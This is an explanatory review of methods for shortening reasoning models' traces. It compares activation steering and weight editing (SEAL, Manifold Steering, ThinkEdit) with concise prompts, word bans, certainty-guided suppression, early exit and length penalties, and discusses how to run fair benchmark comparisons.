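# Shortening AI reasoning by activation steering and weight editing, compared with prompting, length penalties and distillation

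## Reasoning traces, internal directions and what makes a comparison fair

Reasoning models are large language models that write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. The trace consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model generates one at a time. In it, the model sets up the problem, calculates, and often returns to earlier steps. A step that checks, doubts or revises earlier ones is called a reflection. Many reflections begin with a word such as "Wait", and much of this checking does not change the answer.

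Since 2025, researchers have looked for the internal activity that accompanies reflection in models with public weights, and have tried to reduce it to shorten reasoning traces. Simpler methods include asking the model to be concise, blocking the word "Wait", cutting the trace off early, and retraining the model to be brief. It is not yet known whether using knowledge of a model's internals achieves anything these methods do not.

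### What long traces cost

A single answer can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers. OpenAI bills them as output even though users never see them, and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list, puts GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens. At that price a 10,000-token trace costs 50 cents. Cutting it by 30% saves 15 cents, or $150,000 over a million questions. (Steering needs access to the weights, so in practice the saving goes to whoever runs an open-weight model, and it comes as processor time.)

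Users also wait longer, because latency and compute grow with the token count, as *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of token efficiency, notes. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the outputs of reasoning models become about five times longer each year. A long trace can also use up the token limit before any visible answer appears, so the user pays without getting an answer.

Length alone is no fault, since hard problems need long work. Overthinking is the part that does not pay: *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) describes it as spending computation on thought tokens that bring little or no gain in performance. Here is an invented trace for the question of what twelve pens cost when a pack of three costs $2:

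> Twelve pens make four packs of three. Each pack costs $2, so the total is $8. Wait, let me check that. Twelve divided by three is four, and four times two is eight. Alternatively, each pen costs two thirds of a dollar, and twelve times that is eight again. The answer is $8.

The right answer stands after 16 of the 52 words. The other 36 confirm it twice and repeat it.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the early measurements in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. On the question in their title, reasoning models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones. One response, from the open-weight model QwQ-32B-Preview, gave 13 separate solutions in 901 tokens, although it had reached 5 after 39 tokens. The researchers defined outcome efficiency as the number of tokens up to the first correct answer divided by the total, averaged over the test, with a zero for any response that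 never reaches a correct answer. The pen trace would score about 31%, counting words instead of tokens, and the 2+3 response 4.3%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, outcome efficiency was 52.3% for QwQ-32B-Preview and 51.0% for DeepSeek-R1. When a response contained the right answer, the first solution had it more than 92% of the time. Models went through more rounds of solving on easy problems than on hard ones, 3.7 against 3.0 for QwQ-32B-Preview.

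These figures describe early reasoning models, and Chen and colleagues calculated them using the correct answers, which a model doesn't have while it is reasoning. Some checks are also useful. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a study of steering on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, includes a trace in which the model computes an area of 624 for a figure whose area the problem gives as 288. In the next paragraph, which begins with "But", the model identifies the contradiction. A method that suppresses every "But" and "Wait" would also suppress the "But" that introduces this check.

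The habit probably comes from training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000.

### Directions inside the model

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model carries a vector, or list of numbers, up through the stack. This vector is called the residual stream, and it has 2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model Vitenko steered. Each layer reads the vector and adds its results to it, first from its attention part and then from a small feed-forward network. The attention part is divided into heads. Each head weighs the earlier tokens, mixes information from them, and passes the mixture through its own output matrix into the stream. Because each head's output is added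 to the stream, a researcher can isolate what one head contributed.

The activations are the numbers in the stream at a given moment, and a direction is a vector in the same space that goes with some behavior. The usual way to find a direction is to take the difference of means, which is the average activation in examples that show the behavior minus the average in examples that do not. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) had models solve 1,000 grade-school word problems. At every layer, they subtracted the average activation of traces below 100 tokens from that of traces above 1,000 tokens. In *Reflection Steering*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) contrast positions inside reflective steps with positions outside them. For a comparison direction, Vitenko subtracts the average state just before a "Wait" paragraph from the average state just before an ordinary one, over 297 correct traces.

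These vectors are different, even though they share a name. Each also includes every other difference between the two groups it was computed from. Traces above 1,000 tokens presumably come from harder problems, so a length direction may be partly a difficulty direction. Hu and colleagues warn that a reflection direction can mix in reasoning content, token position and trace length, and that suppressing it may also weaken useful reasoning.

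### Adding a vector, removing a component, editing a weight

Take a toy model whose residual stream has two numbers. Reflective states average (1, 5) and ordinary states average (4, 1). The difference is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one: v = (−0.6, 0.8). Activation steering applies the rule

h′ = h + αv

where h is the current state, h′ the new one, and α the steering strength. A positive α pushes toward reflection, a negative one away from it. With h = (2, 3) and α = −2 the new state is (2 + 1.2, 3 − 1.6) = (3.2, 1.4).

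How much reflection did the old state hold? Its component along v is 2 × (−0.6) + 3 × 0.8 = 1.2. Steering took away 2, so the new state sits at −0.8, past zero and out on the far side. Projection removal subtracts only what is there:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

For (2, 3) this gives (2.72, 2.04), whose component along v is zero. The two rules differ most on a state with no reflection in it, such as (4, 3).

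| State before | Adding −2v | Removing the component along v |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (3.2, 1.4) | (2.72, 2.04) |
| (4, 3) | (5.2, 1.4) | (4, 3), unchanged |

The values of α in different papers cannot be compared directly because each paper scales its intervention differently. Hu and colleagues remove a fraction of the component, where α = 1 removes nothing and α = 0.7 removes 30%. Vitenko adds a vector only at paragraph breaks and multiplies it by the length of the current state, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the state. Sun and colleagues steer every layer with α between −0.08 and 0.08, using vectors not scaled to length one.

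A weight edit makes its change once, before the model runs. Sun and colleagues pick the heads that write most strongly along a chosen direction and replace each one's output matrix W by W(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. This is projection removal built into the head: if it used to write (2, 3) into the stream, it now writes (2.72, 2.04). The other heads and the feed-forward networks can still write along v, so the edit is narrower than cleaning the whole stream, and it needs no extra code during generation. (Their aim was to lengthen traces that were too short. The algebra is the same for shortening, with another direction.)

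### What counts as black-box

"Black-box" normally means that one sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Here it is used more loosely for any method that uses no finding about the model's internal representations. A prompt asking for brevity is black-box in the strict sense. A word ban is black-box only in the looser sense, because lowering the chance of "Wait" requires access to the token probabilities during generation. Early exit, which ends the reasoning once a trial answer looks confident or settled, needs those probabilities and control over decoding. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) notes that forced stopping in general requires control over decoding.

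A length penalty requires training. In one reward that Lee and colleagues test, a correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 that shrinks as the trace grows, so it earns 1.27 if it uses a tenth of the token limit and 1.15 if it uses half. Distillation also requires training, on traces from another model or from a modified copy of the same model. It is black-box as long as nobody steered the model that wrote the traces. None of these methods requires knowing where reflection is located in the network.

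Anyone who can steer a model can also ban words from its output, stop it early or, with enough compute, retrain it. Steering is therefore worth using only if it beats the best of these alternatives. It also saves little computation compared with prompting. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) calculates that even a 400-token steering prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens, and recommends that researchers start from a prompting baseline. Prompting had already beaten steering on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models toward mentioning given concepts.

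### The conditions of a fair comparison

Both methods should be tested on the same questions and the same model, with the same decoding settings and token limit, because small changes in setup can shift scores considerably. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, reran nine reasoning models on mathematics tests. Changing only the random seed gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in accuracy, with the largest deviations on the smallest tests. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. Several published gains disappeared in the rerun.

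A tight token limit can make the comparison unfair. Some of the unmodified model's traces never finish and count as wrong, so a shortening method can gain accuracy merely because more traces finish within the limit.

Sampling each question several times reduces the noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests such as AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems worth 3.3 percentage points each. Each comparison should also include a new run of the unmodified model. Vitenko sampled the same 400 questions four times each in two separate runs, and the unmodified model scored 91.4% in one and 90.2% in the other. Comparing a method with the unmodified model's score from the other run would make the method look 1.2 points better or worse.

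Tuning is harder to equalize. Vitenko chose strengths for the main steering directions on development questions that share no text with the test questions. Hu and colleagues ran two rival steering methods at their default settings but chose the strength of their own method after seeing task results, and they acknowledge that the comparison does not equalize tuning. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* treats results from settings chosen this way as an upper bound on what a user could get, which seems right.

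Comparisons also depend on which tokens are counted. DEER, an early-exit method, generates trial answers and discards them, and Vitenko includes those tokens in its total. Some studies count only the reasoning trace, while others also count the final answer. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, halving the reasoning saves 50% by the first count and 40% by the second. *DoubtLess* (2026) computes its length change over every problem, whereas earlier work used only the problems that both the method and the unmodified model solved in every run. The older measure therefore excludes any problem where shortening led to a wrong answer. Even an accurate token count doesn't measure speedup, because extra code and interruptions also take time.

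Steering also needs a control in which a random vector of the same norm is added at the same places. If the random vector shortened traces equally well, the steering vector's particular direction would have contributed nothing. In Vitenko's tests, random vectors did not shorten traces.

### When neither method wins

Suppose an unmodified model answers 1,000 questions, and two methods each shorten its traces.

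| | Correct | Mean tokens | Tokens saved | Accuracy change | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 900 | 5,000 | – | – | 5,556 |
| Method A | 870 | 3,000 | 40% | −3.0 points | 3,448 |
| Method B | 895 | 4,000 | 20% | −0.5 points | 4,469 |

Accuracy changes are in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A drop from 90% to 87% is 3 points, but it also means 30% more wrong answers (130 instead of 100 per 1,000 questions), which is the more important figure for some uses.

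When one method saves more tokens and another loses less accuracy, ranking them requires a rule for weighing tokens against accuracy. In Vitenko's results on MATH-500, for example, a steering vector saved more tokens than a concise prompt but lost more accuracy.

Tokens per correct answer favors A, but this measure also favors methods that give up on hard questions. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, switching reasoning off took Qwen3-8B from roughly 32,000 tokens per correct answer to 8,100, although reasoning could still bring substantially higher accuracy on harder tasks. A composite such as the Accuracy-Efficiency Score, which *Beyond Token Length* (2025) reports, combines accuracy and token use into one number, so the ranking depends on how the score weights them.

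A better way is to compare the methods at matched accuracy or at a matched token budget. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows both comparisons side by side. To match accuracy, A's strength can be lowered until it also loses only half a point. A is then better than B if it still saves 25%, but worse if it saves only 15%. Running each method at several strengths and plotting the whole curve gives this comparison for every level of loss. This takes more compute, and many papers report only a single point on the curve.

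The remaining option is to set a tolerable loss beforehand. A method is non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for its accuracy change lies above that limit. Vitenko sets the limit at −2 points, with 95% intervals. Method B, at −0.5, passes if its interval runs from −1.6 to +0.6 and fails if it runs from −2.7 to +1.7, though that failure may only mean that the test had too few questions. Method A fails whatever its interval, because its estimate is already below −2. A method can pass and still show a real decline, as it would with an interval from −1.3 to −0.3. Hu and colleagues use a stricter standard, equivalence within one point in either direction. On a contest with 30 problems, a single question is worth about 3.3 points, which is more than either limit.

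## Prompts, word bans and early stopping: what works without looking inside

The alternatives to steering that need the fewest resources are concise prompts, word bans and early stopping, which don't change the model's weights. Their developers mostly report good results, but some of those results weakened or reversed when another group ran the same method.

### Asking for a shorter trace

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, asked models to think step by step but keep each step to five words at most, and showed them a few examples written by hand. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4o's output fell from 205 tokens to 44 and its accuracy from 95.4% to 91.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar results. Nothing enforces the five-word limit, and the method depends heavily on the examples. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.5%, against 90.4% for ordinary step-by-step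 prompting and 61.9% for answering with no working. Both are ordinary chat models that wrote 200 tokens of working because the prompt asked for it, so the saving may not carry over to models that learned in training to write thousands.

*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts a token limit in the prompt, such as "use less than 50 tokens". On one word problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote 258 tokens with no budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10, so the impossible budget shortened the output less than the tight one. The paper's method, TALE, therefore makes an extra call first, in which the model estimates how many tokens the question needs. Across the paper's mathematics tests, TALE cut GPT-4o-mini's output by 68% and its accuracy by 2.7 points. On the college-level questions, accuracy fell by 8 points.

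They also tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, on those college questions. With the budget, its output fell from 1,164 to 678 tokens (42%) and its accuracy from 97.33% to 96.66%, which looks like one question out of 150. With a prompt that asked for no reasoning, o3-mini used 602 tokens and scored 96.00%, so dropping the request to think step by step would have saved as much as the budget did.

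Open-weight reasoning models respond less reliably. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, the work that introduced DEER, used a token limit in the system prompt as a baseline and set it to the length that DEER had reached. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B saved 39% with no loss. On AIME 2024, where DEER had averaged 7,619 tokens, the model wrote 11,573 with the limit and 10,859 without it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, got more out of the same kind of prompt: savings of 16 to 17% on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with no loss of accuracy, and 9.5% on QwQ-32B with a loss of 2.4 points. (Their row for Qwen3-4B repeats another model's accuracies and lengths digit for digit, so it is best ignored.)

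Reasoning models also miss instructions unrelated to length. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 420 mathematics problems with added instructions, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. The best model, Qwen3-14B, obeyed every instruction in 50.71% of the prompts. Compliance fell as traces grew longer. Harder problems could explain this, since they also produce longer traces, but compliance also fell when the researchers lengthened a small model's traces by appending "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. Repeating the instruction at the end of the trace raised full compliance for Qwen3-32B from 43.81% to 59.29%, but correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. This is indirect evidence about brevity, since length was one of four types of instruction and the limit applied to the response.

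The wording of a concision prompt also affects how much it saves. Vitenko tried two such prompts with Qwen3-1.7B on 400 development questions, mostly grade-school problems. An instruction to solve concisely and avoid repeating calculations or explanations saved 30.3%, while the other prompt saved 5.9%. A steering method that outperforms "a concise prompt" may therefore have been compared with a weak prompt.

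NoThinking, the most extreme of these methods, is a prompt meant to make the model skip its reasoning and answer at once. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it cut Qwen3-14B's token use by 77% and lowered its accuracy by 17.8 points. QwQ-32B still reasoned when given the prompt and used 4% more tokens.

### Effort settings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer an API setting that controls how much their commercial reasoning models reason. OpenAI calls it "reasoning effort" in its developer guide, and lower levels favor speed and fewer tokens over thoroughness. Vitenko, for example, ran gpt-5.6-luna at low effort to judge the quality of traces.

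For most users, the model's effort setting is the baseline that matters, because they already have it and it needs no access to weights or probabilities. It sets a level rather than a number of tokens, so length still varies from question to question. Han and colleagues report only one set of results for o3-mini, which has this setting, so it is unclear whether their budget prompt saves more tokens than a lower effort level would.

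### Banning the words that open a reflection

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoWait, a method that bans certain words by making their probability practically zero. The model cannot disregard this ban as it can a request for brevity. To choose the words, Wang, Feng and colleagues ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and collected the 17 that most often marked a new stretch of reasoning. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "but", "now", "other" and "any", which have many ordinary uses in a proof. For each model, they then found every token in the vocabulary that contains a listed word and removed false matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". During generation, they set the logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) of the remaining tokens to a large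 negative value. The steering method SEAL was tested against a milder logit penalty, which only lowers the scores.

The table gives tokens saved and the accuracy change in points, averaged over five runs. AMC 2023 is a 40-problem contest that is easier than AIME.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 30%, +4.3 | 16%, −2.0 | 31%, +1.3 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 28%, +6.0 | 26%, −0.7 | 23%, +3.3 |
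| Qwen3-32B | 13%, −0.8 | 16%, +2.0 | 14%, −2.2 |

Most of these accuracy changes are smaller than one AIME question is worth, so they are not clear losses or gains. Some of the larger gains may come from the token limit, since Wang and colleagues counted any trace unfinished at 32,768 tokens as wrong. The savings are smaller than the 27% to 51% in the paper's abstract, a range that also covers image and video models. On the image benchmark EMMA-mini, the ban shortened Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's traces by 60% and lowered its accuracy by 7.25 points.

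Under the ban, the 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen3 models, which learned to reason by distillation, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to distillation, which taught these models to imitate traces built around the banned words, so removing the words breaks the structure. Size could be the cause instead, because the distilled Qwen3 models are also the small ones. However, the ban did not hurt Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, which has 14 billion parameters and was trained partly with reinforcement learning. This is evidence against size as the cause.

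In the best case, the ban removes repetition and leaves useful checks in place. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B under the ban still discarded a false root and substituted its solution back into both equations. Without the ban, the model derived the same algebra five times.

Vitenko shows a worse case. Qwen3-1.7B had to find the area of an ellipse, but was blocked from starting a paragraph with any of eight English doubt words. It went on checking in Chinese, with a sentence that means "But let me check carefully once more". The number of paragraphs with English doubt words fell from 13 in the unmodified trace to zero under the ban, which would have looked like a complete success. But the token count fell only 15%, from 3,682 to 3,147. Because a model can express doubt in other ways, counting these words is a poor way to measure how much reflection remains after either steering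 or a ban.

### Banning them only when the answer looks settled

Huang and colleagues' method, CGRS, tries to keep the ban away from the checks that matter. Whenever the model writes a blank line, a side computation appends the words "Final Answer" and lets the model complete them. The main trace does not see this trial answer. The method then computes a certainty score

C = 1 − H / log|V|

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the average entropy over the trial answer, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero and C is 1. Until the next blank line, each token then faces the ban with probability

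p = max(0, (C − 0.9) / 0.1).

In a MATH-500 trace from Huang and colleagues, the score reaches 0.926, which makes p equal to 0.26. The threshold of 0.9 is easy to reach. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, log|V| is 11.9, so the ban starts to apply once the average entropy drops below 1.19, roughly the entropy of a choice among three equally likely tokens.

Across four tests (AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions), CGRS used 25.4% fewer tokens on Qwen3-14B and 30.5% fewer on QwQ-32B, with slightly higher accuracy on both. The largest reduction was 41.9%, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, where accuracy fell by 1.6 points. On Qwen3-4B, CGRS used 38.1% fewer tokens and accuracy fell by 2.0 points.

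The most informative experiment compares the certainty rule with bans applied with a fixed probability. It uses the distilled 7B model on AMC 2023, with three runs of 40 questions.

| Ban | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| Applied to 25% of tokens | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| Applied to 50% of tokens | 80.0% | 3,266 |
| Applied always | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| Guided by certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 |

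The half-time ban and the guided ban produce traces of nearly the same length, but the guided ban scores 8.3 points higher, with 10 more correct answers out of 120. The test is small and covers only one model, but it is close to a comparison at equal token budgets, and it suggests that when a ban applies matters more than how strong it is.

### Ending the reasoning early

Budget forcing, which comes from *s1* (2025) by Muennighoff and colleagues, is the bluntest way to stop a model's reasoning. As Yang and colleagues describe it, when the trace reaches a maximum length, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking, followed by "Final Answer:", to make the model answer. The software can also lengthen a trace by blocking the end marker and appending "Wait".

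A fixed cutoff stops the model regardless of its progress. Yang and colleagues stopped traces after 20% of their reasoning steps. Of the problems the model had solved with its full trace, it still solved 60.8% on MATH-500 but only 35.1% on GPQA Diamond. Stopping early also corrected some wrong answers, most often at 40% of the steps on MATH-500 and at 50% on GPQA Diamond, so no single cutoff suits both.

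DEER makes the stopping point depend on the model's confidence. Each time the model writes "Wait", the method

1. replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer;
2. takes the highest token probability at each position of the trial answer and computes their geometric mean;
3. ends the thinking if that mean exceeds 0.95, or else deletes the trial answer and lets the model continue from "Wait".

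Suppose a trial answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90. Their geometric mean is 0.956, and the model stops reasoning. If the last probability were 0.80, the mean would be 0.919 and the model would continue. According to Vitenko, DEER's official setting for Qwen3 also ends the reasoning once the trace has used 80% of the token budget, so on long traces it includes a form of budget forcing.

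Yang and colleagues found that, on average, DEER reduced token use and raised accuracy for all three models in their main experiment. It cut Qwen3-14B's token use by 59% on GSM8K and 30% on AIME 2024. The largest cuts were in programming, up to 80% for the distilled 7B model, with accuracy flat. Huang and colleagues later ran DEER for comparison with CGRS, and three models and four tests appear in both papers. The table shows each paper's averages over those four tests.

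| Model | DEER's developers | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% saved, +5.9 points | 20.9% saved, −2.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.9% saved, +1.1 points | 38.8% saved, −5.7 points |
| QwQ-32B | 16.0% saved, +1.9 points | 13.3% saved, −0.5 points |

Huang and colleagues had a competing method to promote, but that alone can't explain such wide gaps. Without DEER, the distilled 7B model averaged 57.9% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 66.8% in Huang and colleagues', so DEER had more room to improve accuracy in the former. One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows the unmodified model verifying in a loop without ever reaching an answer, and they found that DEER gains more accuracy when the token limit is tight. Part of the +5.9 probably comes from DEER getting answers from traces that would otherwise not have finished.

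The baselines and savings nearly agree in the Qwen3-14B row, so it needs another explanation. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) offers a plausible one. Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires them to produce the end-of-thinking marker themselves after the trial answer. On MATH-500, stopping on confidence alone gave lower accuracy than stopping on this marker alone. If Huang and colleagues ran DEER without the marker requirement, the model would stop too early, and accuracy would suffer most on hard problems. Their largest loss was indeed on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 68.9% to 56.7%.

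QwQ-32B often keeps reasoning after the marker that should end its thinking, so any method that relies on the marker shortens its output only a little. CGRS doesn't use the marker, and in tests of both methods it shortened QwQ-32B's output by more than twice as much as DEER did.

Even so, DEER is a strong baseline. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), Jayabahu and Adeleke trained a stopping direction into a model's weights, but they do not claim to beat DEER on the raw trade-off between length and accuracy.

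### Access and running costs

| Method | What the user must control | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concise prompt, fixed token budget | The prompt | A few input tokens |
| TALE | The prompt | One call to estimate the budget |
| Effort setting | A parameter of the service | None |
| NoWait | Token scores during generation | Almost none, after building a word list for each tokenizer |
| CGRS | Token scores, and a side computation | A trial answer at every blank line |
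| Budget forcing | Decoding | Almost none |
| DEER | Token probabilities and decoding | A trial answer at "Wait" |

Trial answers are short in mathematics, but in programming they can be whole programs, and the time spent writing them offsets some of the time saved. Yang and colleagues therefore built a version of DEER that writes the trial answer while continuing the trace in parallel. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the original version reduced the time per answer by 28% to 40%, and the parallel version reduced it by 36% to 59%.

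## Steering directions tested by their own authors

By August 2025, the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) listed eight papers that used activation steering or related methods to reduce overthinking, and more papers followed. Developers usually ran the first tests of their own methods, and different developers chose different methods for comparison.

Four of these methods start from a difference of means: SEAL, Manifold Steering, Activation-Steered Compression (ASC) and ReflCtrl. They differ in which examples they average over and at which tokens they change the activations.

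### How SEAL builds its vector

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had each model solve 1,000 training problems from MATH, the collection behind MATH-500. They cut every trace at its blank lines and sorted the pieces by keyword:

- A piece that begins with "Alternatively", or contains a phrase such as "another approach", counts as a transition, where the model changes its line of attack.
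- A piece that begins with "Wait", or contains a phrase such as "let me check" or "make sure", counts as a reflection.
- Everything else counts as execution, the step-by-step work.

They recorded the residual stream at each piece's blank line, which is a token like any other, and subtracted one average from the other:

S = (average over execution) − (average over reflection and transition)

As the model generates, SEAL adds αS to the state at one layer at every blank line. The developers set α to 1, so a state at the reflective average moves exactly to the execution average, and a state already at the execution average moves the same distance beyond it. They used layer 20 of 28 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its 1.5B version.

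The keyword rules need not be precise. A vector based only on the opening words "Wait" and "Alternatively" did as well on MATH-500 as one based on the full keyword list. But accuracy depends heavily on which group the vector weakens. Weakening execution cut the 7B model's MATH-500 accuracy from 85.8% to 65.0%.

These tests compared SEAL only with a logit penalty on words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The developers tried subtracting 1, 3, 10 and 20 from the words' scores, and 3 usually worked best. Subtracting 3 multiplies a word's odds by about 0.05, so a "Wait" with a 50% chance drops to about 5%. Subtracting 20 effectively bans the word, so the tests covered both mild and severe penalties. They did not include a concise prompt or early exit.

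### The decoding setting changes the gain

Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. They repeated some of these tests with sampling, in which the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and averaged three runs. The table gives accuracy and mean token count on MATH-500, with the penalty applied to both reflection and transition words.

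| Model and decoding | Unmodified | Logit penalty | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, greedy | 67.0%, 4,526 | 76.6%, 3,340 | 78.0%, 3,154 |
| Distilled 1.5B, sampling | 79.9%, 4,021 | 80.3%, 3,218 | 81.6%, 2,976 |
| Distilled 7B, greedy | 85.8%, 3,389 | 87.4%, 2,807 | 89.4%, 2,661 |
| Distilled 7B, sampling | 89.7%, 3,334 | 90.3%, 2,831 | 91.3%, 2,695 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, greedy | 90.4%, 2,113 | 89.4%, 1,966 | 91.0%, 1,716 |
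| QwQ-32B, sampling | 91.1%, 3,650 | 92.1%, 3,150 | 92.5%, 3,160 |

On the 1.5B model, SEAL adds 11 points of accuracy with greedy decoding but only 1.7 with sampling. The gain shrinks mostly because sampling alone raises the unmodified model's accuracy by 12.9 points, which puts it above SEAL with greedy decoding. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, give sampling at a temperature of 0.6 as the official recommendation for these models, so the sampled results are closer to normal use.

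The likely reason is that a model decoding greedily has no randomness to break a repeating loop, so almost any push that changes the next token may end it. The SEAL paper shows a trace in which the 7B model reached the right answer, 12, several times, kept rechecking and switching, and finally gave a wrong one. Not every greedy result fits this explanation. A penalty on reflection words alone raised the 1.5B model's greedy accuracy by 8 points while saving only 2% of its tokens. With sampling, the same penalty saved 15% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

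For anyone choosing between steering and a penalty, the gap between those two matters more than the gain over the unmodified model. On the 1.5B model the gap hardly depends on decoding: 1.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.3 with sampling, with 6% to 8% fewer tokens. On the 7B model it shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.0. On QwQ-32B, SEAL leads by 0.4 points, or two questions out of 500, and uses 10 more tokens. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, found that QwQ-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points, so a gap of 0.4 between two averages of three runs could easily be chance. (The greedy QwQ row uses the earlier Preview model, so it cannot isolate the effect of decoding.)

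SEAL does better on programming. On the 400 problems of LiveCodeBench, with sampling and a vector computed from mathematics, the 7B model scored 56.3% with SEAL, 53.8% with the penalty and 49.7% unmodified. For QwQ-32B, the scores were 82.8%, 81.5% and 76.2%. The penalty, which only lowers the model's scores for a few words, achieved 62% of SEAL's gain on the 7B model and 80% on QwQ-32B.

The largest saving in the paper's abstract, 50.4%, comes from the 1.5B model on GSM8K with greedy decoding. There the penalty saved 45%.

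### Suppressing a concept or suppressing words

SEAL argues that a penalty acts on words, while steering acts on the concept behind them. A model under a penalty can still write "let me double-check" or "another approach is". In SEAL's counts, the penalty increased such reworded reflections and transitions, and steering reduced them. Similarly, in Vitenko's ellipse trace, a model that could not open a paragraph with an English doubt word checked its work in Chinese.

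SEAL acts at blank lines, just where the model picks the first word of the next paragraph, so its vector might be another form of penalty on "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tests this idea on vectors that induce backtracking, in which a model abandons its current approach. It multiplies each vector by the matrix that turns the final state into token scores, which shows which words' scores the vector directly raises. Vectors from a base model, the version before reasoning training, did not directly raise the scores of backtracking words, yet they made the reasoning model backtrack. Vectors from later layers did raise those scores, but they steered less well.

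This makes the skeptic's view less likely, although the experiment added backtracking and SEAL removes it. The count of reworded checks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a trace can have fewer of them without being shorter. On MATH-500, the penalty shortened QwQ-32B's traces as much as SEAL did.

### Pushing too hard

SEAL's developers found that removing as many reflections and transitions as possible did not always give the best accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues examined high steering strengths more closely, using a direction built from extreme cases. From 20,000 mathematics questions, they kept 500 on which all five of a model's responses ran past 16,000 tokens and contained more than 20 hesitation words each, and another 500 on which all five stayed under 1,000 tokens and contained none. They took the model's state at a "wait" inside the trace for the long responses, and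 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, for the short ones.

The two groups therefore differ in more than overthinking. The states in one group come from the word "wait" after a long stretch of work on a presumably hard problem, while those in the other follow an easy question.

The intervention subtracts the activations' component along this direction, r, at every layer and every token. The strength α sets how much is subtracted, and α = 1 removes the whole component. On the distilled 7B model, traces became shorter as α rose, then leveled off, and beyond α = 1.5 grew again almost to their original length. By then the model had begun to break down. When asked which power of 4 equals 8, it wrote a 1 followed by a long string of zeros.

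Huang, Chen and colleagues blame noise in the direction. They had averaged only 100 examples per group in a space with thousands of dimensions, which leaves random error in every dimension. They used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and ten of these accounted for more than 70% of the variance. Manifold Steering keeps only the part of r that lies along the main components and rescales it to length one. If the activations varied only in their first two numbers, the direction (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) would become (0.48, 0.64, 0) and, after rescaling, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

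With the cleaned direction, the saving no longer leveled off. It reached 77% at α = 0.5, but accuracy fell, so the developers chose α = 0.3 for this model. Their derivation treats everything outside the main components as noise, so the projection would also discard any part of the real overthinking signal that lies there.

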